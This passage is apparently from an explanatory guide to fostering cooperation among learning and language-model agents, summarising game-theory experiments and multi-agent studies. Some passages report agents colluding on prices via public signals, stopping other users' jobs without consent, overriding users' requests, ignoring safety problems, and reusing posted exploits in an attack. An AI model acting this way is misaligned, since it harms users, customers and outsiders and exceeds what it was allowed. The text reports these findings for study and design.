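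The drawback is inequality, which was higher on maps where walls made it easier to exclude others. Suppose four agents would each collect 20 apples on an open map. If one fences off a patch and collects 60 while the others still collect 20 each, the total rises from 80 to 120, but equality falls from 1 to 0.75 because the owner keeps the entire gain. A designer could reduce this inequality by assigning regions of similar value before training, so that agents don't have to fight over them.

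Language-model agents sometimes divide up their work in a similar way. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a forum post, reports that in Anthropic's tests on shared code, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked together but coordinated poorly and left conflicting changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models largely avoided this by keeping to their own files. However, 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese digest of the research, warns that agents in such groups can become isolated from one another. Territories suit work that agents can do separately, and are less useful when the parts have to fit together.

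### Letting agents choose their partners

When a program pairs agents at random, a defector always gets another partner. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) compared random pairing with letting agents choose their partners. Over 14 runs, agents that could choose learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes. Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate.

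When agents can choose their partners, a good reputation is valuable because it brings more games. Suppose each agent in the running example picks one partner per round and also plays everyone who picks it. A cooperator that picks another cooperator and is picked by two more plays three games and earns 9. A known defector that nobody picks plays only one game and earns at most 4.

But defectors can also pick cooperators. A cooperator that only defectors pick earns 3 from the partner it chooses and nothing from the defectors, which is less than the 4 a defector gets by exploiting it. In the version in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), each pairing lasts ten rounds and an agent can't refuse a partner that picks it. Agents then need to defend themselves during the game, for example by playing Tit-for-Tat.

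### How much agents should know about one another

Agents need some record of how others have behaved to choose partners well, but a fuller record can also help defectors choose their victims. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested this with 32 agents that could pick any of the others. Agents saw a candidate's last one, five or ten moves, and in half of the settings they also saw a number identifying each agent. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

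Without identities, the length of the record did not significantly affect the final level of cooperation. But cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds when the record held a single move, and peaked at around 100,000 rounds when it was longer. Son and colleagues explain that a single cooperative move could come from an agent that always cooperates or from one that retaliates, so a defector can't tell which is safe to exploit. A longer record reveals retaliators because it usually includes some of their defections.

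Adding identities to the one-move record reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of games. With records of five or ten moves, it was above 50% and no longer significantly different from that in groups without identities. Son and colleagues' explanation is that a defector has to learn only how to treat the one agent it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to recognise many different exploiters.

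Identities may do less harm if agents use them only to choose partners. In Anastassacos and colleagues' successful experiment, the networks that chose partners had implicit information about identity, but the networks that played the game did not. A designer could copy this separation, though Son and colleagues did not test it directly. The language models in CoopEval cooperated less when given a fuller history than when given only their partner's own record, although the reason may be different.

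### Who is connected to whom

Even when agents can't choose their partners, a designer can limit whom they meet. Son and colleagues also placed 32 agents on networks and had each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly drawn neighbours for 100,000 rounds. They generated 100 networks of each of three types.

Agents defected more in denser networks. When the chance of a link between any two agents was above 20%, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. In one type of network, where agents had four links each on average, they also defected more when it took fewer steps to get from one agent to another. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average distance was above 3.5 steps, but exceeded 90% when it was below 3.

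Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours keeps meeting partners with different strategies, which has much the same effect as making it less patient. In the running example, an agent that defects gains 1 now but loses 3 in its next game if its partner there retaliates. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is the better choice if more than about 34% of its neighbours retaliate. Suppose 8 of the 32 agents retaliate. An agent with two of them among its four neighbours should cooperate, but one linked to everyone faces retaliation only about 26% of the time and should defect. Small neighbourhoods can therefore sustain cooperation even when the population has too few retaliators to sustain it with everyone linked.

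Son and colleagues attribute the effect of distance to how fast defection spreads, since each agent's change of strategy affects its neighbours first. Longer paths would presumably slow the spread of cooperation too, so cutting links is safer for protecting a group that already cooperates than for restoring cooperation in one that doesn't.

Agents can also cut links themselves. In the running example, if agents that don't play get 0, an exploited cooperator loses nothing by leaving, while the defector loses the 4 it was getting. The punishments described earlier, by contrast, lowered the punisher's reward. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fixed one agent's policy in each pair and let the other learn. The option to change links encouraged mutual cooperation even when the fixed agent always offered to cooperate and so was easy to exploit.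 Agents learned to cooperate before they learned to shun defectors, and this ostracism then reinforced the cooperation. A designer who adds this option should therefore not expect ostracism to work from the start.

A planner can manage the links instead. McKee and colleagues (2023) used deep reinforcement learning to train one that recommends changes to people's connections, and tested it on human groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a planner that takes the network into account when dividing resources among overlapping local groups. The researchers also turned the planner's learned policy into simpler rules that people can inspect. But the simulated population in this study changes strategy by a fixed formula, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from their own rewards.

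### Letting agents talk

Agents that share a resource may want to preserve it but may not know how much each can safely take. Suppose five agents fish in a pond that holds 100 fish, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to 100. The agents can take 10 each every month forever. If they try to take 15 each month, they leave 25 fish in the first month, which become 50, and they empty the pond in the second. Talking lets them agree on the safe amount. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, communication helped the agents preserve it.

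Giving agents a communication channel doesn't remove the temptation to exceed a ten-fish limit, and they can use it to make false promises or agree to overcharge customers. Closing the channel may not prevent collusion. 冷眸 reports that Anthropic's agents could fix prices through public signals without communicating directly.

Communication also makes a group more capable, whatever its aim. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. 冷眸 reports that they found 266, while agents working independently found 21. Much of the difference arose because the forum group used about four times as much computation, measured in output tokens, and searched more code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the forum led agents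 to flaws that the independent searches missed. Attackers benefit from communication too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits others had posted on a message board to carry out an attack that might otherwise have failed.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Communication may not be enough when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. No agent was told to compete, but the users' requests could not all be met in full. Teams that could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in every environment.

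Each of 4 to 16 researchers had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't talk. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12%, 32% and 2%. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

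Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per episode. Agents running on Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher scores, so the group's total score would have hidden the conflict.

Adding a team leader raised the score at every team size, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams with a leader beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not 16.

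**A queue for software changes.** Four agents each had to fix a piece of code, pass automatic tests and merge the fix before a deadline. They shared one or two test machines, so they could not merge every change in time. On average, Opus 5 teams merged 81% of the achievable value, and the coordinator merged 92%. The table shows the hardest scenario, which had one test machine.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
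|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a leader but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the lowest priority drops out | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a leader, where everyone knows the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the leader drops the lowest priority | 95% | 96% |

A leader without guidance worsened results here, although leaders had helped with the computing budget. Opus 5 needed only the priority order, while Sonnet 5 also needed a rule that the least important change would wait. That rule lowered Opus 5's results in the two easier scenarios to 80% and 79%, from 89% and 91% without any fix. The last four rows are based on only about five episodes each. The coordinator did not know the official order, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator with the same information.

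In a fully booked clinic, each caller's agent had to find an urgent patient a same-day slot by moving a routine patient, then rebook the displaced patient. When the facts about a patient's urgency were spread over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%. When a single call contained all the facts, the teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. The main problem for the Sol teams was therefore combining information from different calls.

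Opus 5 teams, by contrast, succeeded about 70% of the time in both cases. In 57% of their failures with scattered facts, the agent handling the patient already had all the information it needed. Many of these agents chose a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because all the agents could already read shared patient notes.

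Clearer instructions worked best. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information relayed by another caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both final rates were higher than those for coordinators without these instructions.

**Group orders and bookings.** Personal assistants filled a shared food cart or arranged a trip, and one user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that received the request in time honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not.

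Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which teams had failed, because some would succeed on a second attempt anyway.

| Change for the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agents must read all messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

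A leader made almost no difference because it could order too early as easily as any other agent. Forcing agents to read their messages addressed the early ordering itself, but not every problem. Agents also overrode other users' requests in most episodes and often made unsupported claims about people.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably fix this, but making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

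A coordinator is a useful benchmark but not always a practical remedy. It has to see everyone's requests, and users from rival companies may not want to share them. Workspaces that develop without a designer may also have no one who can appoint a coordinator.

### Choosing what to change

The clinic and the group orders show why a designer should find the cause before choosing a fix. For agents that share an environment, the following order puts the cheapest tests first:

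1. **Give all the requests to one agent.** If it also does badly, the resource may be too scarce or the task too hard. Add resources or improve the agents before trying to make them cooperate.
2. **If one agent does well, give every team member the same facts.** If the team recovers, the information was not reaching the right agent. Use shared notes, or block important actions until agents have read their messages.
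3. **If the agents have the facts but stall or work in the wrong order, state the priorities.** Say what should give way when not everything fits. Add a leader only if this is not enough, and test the leader with and without guidance.
4. **If agents know what would be best for the group and still defect, look at how they profit.** If they gain by removing rivals, make attacks less effective or the resource less scarce. If they exhaust a common stock, divide it into territories of similar value. If they move from one victim to the next, let agents choose their partners or limit how many they meet.
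5. **Let the agents adapt, then measure the payoffs again.** Check equality and harm to outsiders as well as the total, since walls can enrich one agent and better communication can help a cartel.

If defecting still pays after the last step, the designer will need to change the rewards or enforce an agreement.

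## Adding cooperative agents to the group

A designer often controls only some of the agents in a group. For example, a company that sends an agent into a market can't retrain its rivals' agents or change the market's rules, but it can choose how its own agent behaves. The new agent helps the group if it makes cooperation worthwhile for the agents it meets.

### What a useful newcomer does

An agent that always cooperates does not achieve this. In the running example, its partner gets 4 a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Agents that put a large fixed weight on their partner's reward have the same weakness.

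In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish agent against a partner with a fixed policy. The agents played the Coin Game, where an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 and its partner loses 2. When the fixed agent never took coins of the learner's colour, the learner took coins of both colours.

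They argue that a newcomer should instead have four properties, which they trace to Robert Axelrod's research on Tit-for-Tat in the 1980s:

- It starts by cooperating. Two agents that copied each other but opened with defection would defect forever.
- It answers defection, so that exploiting it doesn't pay.
- It forgives. If one of two Tit-for-Tat agents defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2 a round instead of 3. Cooperating now and then after a defection ends the cycle.
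- It is easy to read. A partner that can't see how its own moves affect the newcomer's has no reason to change them.

Too much forgiveness removes the incentive to cooperate. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a newcomer that always rewards cooperation can forgive up to 63% of defections without removing that incentive.

### How many reciprocators are enough

Suppose agents from a large population meet in random pairs, and each pair plays many rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the total reward of the agent on the left.

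| | Meets Tit-for-Tat | Meets a permanent defector | Meets an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Permanent defector | 13 | 10 | 40 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Tit-for-Tat earns 1 less against a defector than another defector would, because it loses the first round, but it earns 17 more against a Tit-for-Tat agent than a defector would. Tit-for-Tat agents therefore need to meet each other only a small share of the time to make up for their losses.

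To find that share, let x be the proportion of Tit-for-Tat agents, let everyone else always defect, and let d be the discount factor. Multiplying the totals by 1 − d turns them into averages per round. Tit-for-Tat averages 3x + d(1 − x), and a defector averages (4 − 3d)x + (1 − x). The difference is 2dx − (1 − d), so Tit-for-Tat does better when

x > (1 − d) / 2d.

At d = 0.9, the threshold is about 5.6%. It falls to 0.5% at d = 0.99 and rises to 50% at d = 0.5. At d = ⅓, even a population made up almost entirely of reciprocators would not be enough.

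Unconditional cooperators raise the threshold because defectors can easily exploit them. If unconditional cooperators make up a fifth of the population, the share of Tit-for-Tat agents must exceed 15.6% instead of 5.6%. Adding them can therefore make defection the better strategy in a population where reciprocity used to be.

The formula assumes random matching, long encounters and no mistakes. An agent can't meet itself, so in a group of 20, two Tit-for-Tat agents still do slightly worse than the 18 defectors, while three do better. Fewer would be enough if the Tit-for-Tat agents could find one another. If partners change every round, a Tit-for-Tat agent can't respond to its partner's last move. The language models in CoopEval cooperated much less when their partners kept changing.

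The formula also compares only two strategies. At d = 0.9, a learner still choosing between always cooperating and always defecting gets a higher reward from cooperating only if more than 37% of its partners play Tit-for-Tat.

A designer also can't expect learners to become the first reciprocators on their own. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of learners that remembered only the previous round, in games that averaged 20 rounds and started as though both players had just cooperated. The pairs reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every round. In an evolving population, a few Tit-for-Tat agents can spread because they benefit from meeting one another, but two learners that start without a strategy have no such agents to meet.

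### Recognising defection in complex games

Tit-for-Tat needs to know whether its partner has just defected. In a game with many steps, a move towards a coin might be the start of a theft or a harmless detour. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built an agent, approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat or amTFT, that judges moves by what they are worth to the partner:

1. Before the game, train one pair of policies on the sum of both rewards and another on each agent's own reward. These become the cooperative and defecting policies.
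2. During the game, compare each of the partner's moves with the one the cooperative policy would have made. If they differ, simulate the game from both and estimate how much the partner gained.
3. Add up these gains, and keep cooperating while the total is below a limit.
4. Once the total passes the limit, defect for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then reset the total and cooperate again.

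In the running example, a partner gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is enough to deter a partner that cares about the future. A permanent defector would still average 2.5 against this agent, because it could exploit the agent each time it returned to cooperation. Three rounds of punishment would cut that average to 1.75.

The table shows average total rewards in the Coin Game. Grim is a stricter agent that defects for the rest of the game after any move its own cooperative policy would not have made.

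| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a defector | Reward of a cooperative partner | Reward of a defecting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defects | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Grim did no better than a permanent defector, even when paired with a copy of itself. Two networks can both cooperate but take different routes to the same coin, and Grim treats the difference as defection. amTFT looks at the partner's gain, so it ignores differences that don't affect that gain. When it replaced the fixed agent in the earlier training experiment, the selfish learner learned to cooperate, and both earned more than a pair of greedy agents. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this experiment in a version of Pong, where training was unstable.

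### Judging a partner by results

amTFT has to see its partner's moves and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, dropped both requirements. Their agent, CCC, looks only at its own reward so far. It simulates games with a cooperator and with a defector to learn what it should have earned by each step. It then sets a threshold between the two, cooperates while its total is above the threshold, and defects while it is below.

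In the running example, a cooperating agent averages 3 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector. With a threshold of 2.7, it would tolerate a partner that defects in up to a tenth of rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, for a broad class of games, CCC eventually earns the full cooperative reward with a cooperator. A partner that keeps CCC below the threshold can't earn more in the long run than it would from mutual defection.

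In Fishery, a game used to test CCC, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and becomes worth 3 to the partner. CCC cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

The two kinds of agent also played Pong with the same partners, under modified scoring. When an agent scores, it gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2. In a risky version, the opponent loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same.

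| Version | Agent | Reward with a copy of itself | Reward against a defector, compared with two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Ordinary | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Always cooperates | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
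| Risky | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary version, CCC did about as well as amTFT with far less computation. In the risky version, partners gained by defecting against CCC. After a defector had scored five points, there was still a 59% chance that CCC had lost nothing, so CCC often detected the defection too late in a game of 1,000 steps. A designer should judge partners by their moves in short games dominated by luck, and by results in long games with hidden moves. Neither agent offers general protection against a partner willing to lose reward to do harm.

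### Bots in human groups

Two well-known experiments placed simple programs, or bots, among people to study different problems. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, distinguishes cooperation (working for a common benefit) from coordination (fitting those efforts together).

The first experiment, in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), tested coordination among people in networks of 20 positions. Each person chose one of three colours, and the group had five minutes to give every position a different colour from its neighbours. The researchers paid everyone according to how quickly the group finished, so nobody gained by letting the others down.

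Groups got stuck when no single person could reduce conflicts by changing colour. In some groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots usually chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts, but some also made random choices. When bots in the best-connected positions chose at random 10% of the time, 85% of groups finished, compared with 67% of all-human groups. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Bots that never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, gave no clear benefit.

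This was the only one of nine combinations of noise and position that differed clearly from the human groups, with a p-value of 0.015. In nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. A further experiment, in which people knew about the bots, gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Random moves are a poor way to resolve a social dilemma. They can provoke retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and lead learners towards the safer but worse outcome in the Stag Hunt.

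In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a true dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents. People had to treat all their neighbours alike. In each round, a few people could make or cut a link. In most conditions with bots, each person was also linked to one bot.

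| What the bots did | People cooperating in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered people random changes to their links | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered people new links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered people the chance to cut links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated or played Tit-for-Tat did not prevent the decline. Tit-for-Tat may have failed because it repaid too little. A person with about 5.4 neighbours paid 27 cents to cooperate, while a Tit-for-Tat bot returned only 10 cents in the next round. The threshold calculated earlier doesn't apply here, because people could not cooperate with the bot while defecting against everyone else.

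Offering new links to cooperators helped defectors find people to exploit. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators form clusters, in which they gradually came to earn more than the defectors. Extra chances to change links can hold cooperation steady, as the random offers show, but cooperation rose only when the bots targeted defectors. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only eight groups.

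In a second stage, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It replaced its own links to defectors with links to cooperators and suggested that its neighbours drop their links to defectors. It introduced a neighbour to another cooperator only when that neighbour had no defectors left to drop. These introductions eventually made up over half of its interventions, so the same offer can help once cooperators have formed a cluster.

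Tit-for-Tat bots can promote cooperation when people deal with one partner at a time. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people, who were told whether their partner was a bot or a person. Tit-for-Tat bots promoted cooperation, while uncooperative bots made people less cooperative with the next person they met. But people also cooperated less with bots than with humans, and this reluctance carried over to their next human partner. A designer should therefore check how people treat one another after dealing with bots.

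### When users copy the most profitable agent

Cooperative agents also have to survive competition for users. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could switch to whichever kind of agent earned more. Six language models, instructed to be either "collective" or "exploitative", wrote strategies for three games. The models then turned these strategies into short programs, so the researchers could inspect them in advance and run hundreds at once.

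In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource, and they destroy it if all of them are greedy in even one round. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

At first, users were evenly divided among the models and instructions. After each generation, the 64 highest earners kept their agents. The others copied users in proportion to what those users had earned, with a 10% chance of a random change. This continued for 200 generations, or until one combination of model and instruction reached 75% of the population. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each setting.

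| Group size | | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Most common instruction at the end | Exploitative | Exploitative | Collective |
| 4 | Share of possible welfare gain achieved | 20% | 52% | 73% |
| 64 | Most common instruction at the end | Exploitative | Exploitative | Exploitative |
| 64 | Share of possible welfare gain achieved | 12% | 20% | 5% |

Exploitative agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 won every public goods simulation, although groups made up only of these agents earned the minimum possible. In any group, an agent that contributes nothing earns exactly 1 more than one that contributes. Users who copy high earners therefore move towards the agents that lower everyone's earnings.

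Cooperators can escape this only if they mostly meet one another. Suppose that each member of an agent's group is of the agent's own type with probability r, and otherwise comes at random from the population. If agents always contribute or never do, contributors earn more when

r > (n/k − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the group size and k is the factor that multiplies contributions. With k = 2, r must exceed 33% in groups of 4 and 49% in groups of 64. With k = 3, the figures fall to 11% and 32%. Larger benefits and smaller groups therefore both help cooperators.

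Some of this sorting also happens by chance in small groups. In an evenly divided population, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, while a random group of 64 almost never does. Willis and colleagues think this helps explain the common pool result, since that game had the largest difference in reward between collective and exploitative groups.

In larger groups playing the collective risk game, agents running on GPT 5 Mini did extremely badly, even though they were meant to cooperate. Some of their strategies assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds, and punished anyone who didn't follow it. The instructions had ruled out such schedules, and no other agent could know about them, so these agents failed the requirement to be easy to read.

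A later version of the study kept Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the other five models with two newer ones, and changed the copying rule. In one set of simulations with groups of four, collective agents ended with about 40%, 19% and 55% of the population, in the order of the table, compared with about 11%, 9% and 20% in groups of 64. The risk in large groups therefore does not depend on one set of models. Gemini's selfish agents did comparatively well among themselves, apparently because they were more likely to start by cooperating.

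The simulated users saw one another's earnings and could switch freely. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or find switching expensive, so Willis and colleagues treat the results as a warning rather than a forecast.

### What protects cooperators from selection

Selection can favour cooperators when agents play in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In populations of 12, agents with higher payoffs multiplied until one type took over. The table averages the results over 12 combinations of model and prompt.

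| Aggressive share at the start | Runs that aggressive agents took over | The same, with 10% of moves reversed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 67% | 42% | 65% |

If payoffs made no difference, aggressive agents' chance of taking over would equal their starting share of the group. Without errors, they took over much less often than that. When there were errors and most agents were aggressive, cooperating had almost no advantage. Letting models criticise and rewrite their strategies also narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative agents for all four models.

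Zúñiga Bolívar does not establish why these results differ from those for hundreds of agents. A plausible reason is the number of players in each game. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the defector, but in a public goods game it punishes everyone who contributed. A designer can limit punishment to defectors by splitting large group interactions into lasting pairs, where the task allows it, and by reducing errors in what agents observe.

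Cooperation also depends on which model the agents run on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-earning half of a population survived each generation and advised its successors. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. Selection may not have caused these changes, since each new generation could have drifted in one direction while rewriting its strategies. Comparing these results with a run in which survivors are chosen at random would separate the effect of selection from that of drift.

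Where large groups are unavoidable, institutions offer stronger protection. Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among language models that could use contracts or mediators. Selection favoured cooperation because cooperative agents earned more under these institutions.

Willis and colleagues also suggest that developers could use training or default instructions to bias their models towards collective welfare. A developer that did this alone might lose users to less scrupulous rivals, so it works better as a common standard. The bias should be conditional, because exploitative agents would have more to gain if others cooperated unconditionally.

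An operator that can afford it may keep its reciprocators running whatever they earn. Suppose it keeps Tit-for-Tat agents at 10% of a large population in the running example, where all the other agents are defectors and the discount factor is 0.9. The Tit-for-Tat agents earn 11.1 per encounter on average and the defectors earn 10.3, so users who copy the higher earner will switch to reciprocity. At 3%, the Tit-for-Tat agents would earn 9.6 and the defectors 10.1, so these users would have no reason to switch.

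## Checking that cooperation is real and lasts

A group of agents can cooperate in training and then stop when its partners, payoffs or size change. It can also cooperate at the expense of one of its members, or of people outside the group. The seven tests below check for these failures. The first two need only the rewards the designer has already recorded.

| Test | The repair fails if |
|---|---|
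| 1. Compare the total reward with that of independent learners and with the best joint outcome | The total closes too little of the gap between them |
| 2. Look at each agent's reward | Any agent earns less than it did before the repair |
| 3. Add held-out partners | The agents can't cooperate with willing strangers, or defectors exploit them |
| 4. Freeze the agents and train an adversary against them | The adversary earns clearly more than it would by cooperating |
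| 5. Switch the intervention off and let the agents keep learning | Cooperation collapses, although the designer expected it to last |
| 6. Change the group size and the payoffs | Cooperation collapses after a small change, or continues where it helps nobody |
| 7. Measure what happens to everyone outside the group | Outsiders lose because the agents cooperate |

In the running example, independent learners earn 2 together and full cooperation brings 6, so a repaired pair that earns 5 has closed three quarters of the gap. The designer should decide how much of the gap must be closed before seeing the result. In a larger environment nobody knows the best total, so the designer has to use the total earned by agents trained on the summed reward instead. Those agents can fall well short of the best total, as they did in SocialJax's Clean Up.

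### A good total with a victim

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other three. When they learn independently, they all defect. After a repair, A, B and C cooperate with one another but defect against D, which always cooperates.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| After the repair | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
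| After D learns to defect | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Full cooperation | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The repair raises the average reward from 3 to 7.5, which closes three quarters of the gap to full cooperation, but it lowers D's reward from 3 to 0. A designer who looked only at the total would miss this and accept the repair. Of the four group measures introduced earlier, equality does reflect the problem, but it falls only from 1 to 0.75. The lowest individual reward shows the problem more clearly. The repair is also unlikely to last, because D can get its 3 back by defecting.

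Guo and colleagues saw something similar in OpenSocialJax when they put five different language models on one team. In the public goods game, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the river cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Opus 5.5 team. But Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Opus 5.5 recorded in its notes that one teammate never cleaned, but it kept cleaning.

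In the orchard game, Opus 5.5 instead gave up conserving apples. It had left some to regrow when it played with copies of itself, but its new teammates stripped the trees, and it soon concluded that they would take any apples it left. The mixed team used up the apples as fast as teams of the weaker models did. Guo and colleagues ran each game on only three maps, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

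An uneven division of work can be specialisation rather than exploitation. To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate 1/Σs², where s is each agent's share of the work. Five equal shares give 5, while one agent doing 80% and the others 5% each gives about 1.5. This number fell over time for nearly every team of identical models. In the Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 teams, total cleaning and returns did not fall, which suggests that the agents were specialising. In the GPT-6 teams both fell, which suggests free-riding.

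### Putting agents among strangers

Agents that train together can adjust so closely to one another's habits that they can't work with anyone else. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers who don't test for this may mistake it for progress.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard way to run the test. The agents being tested, called focal agents, can train for any length of time on a map with fixed rules. The researchers then fill some of the player positions on that map with background agents that the focal agents have never encountered. The focal agents can't train on the test beforehand, and their score is their own average reward.

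When focal agents are in the majority, the test shows whether they keep cooperating alongside a few strangers, such as free riders in Clean Up. When they are in the minority, it shows whether they can fit into a group with its own customs, such as taking turns to clean. A further test uses only copies of one focal agent. An agent that only eats apples can do well in Clean Up beside agents that clean, but a group of its copies would run out of apples because none of them would clean.

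Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on 21 maps, sometimes on their own rewards and sometimes on the group's average. In a Stag Hunt, two of the algorithms produced agents that did about equally well in training with either kind of reward. Among strangers, though, the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random play than those trained on their own, because they had only met cooperators and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

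In a long repeated version of the running example, a repaired agent should average close to 3 with a stranger that cooperates conditionally and close to 1 with one that always defects. A low score with the cooperator suggests that the agent relies on a private convention or is too suspicious, and an average near 0 with the defector means that it is easy to exploit.

### How contest entries won without cooperating

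*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 contest in which researchers entered their own agents, built on four of these games. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others, whose background agents the teams couldn't inspect. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier method.

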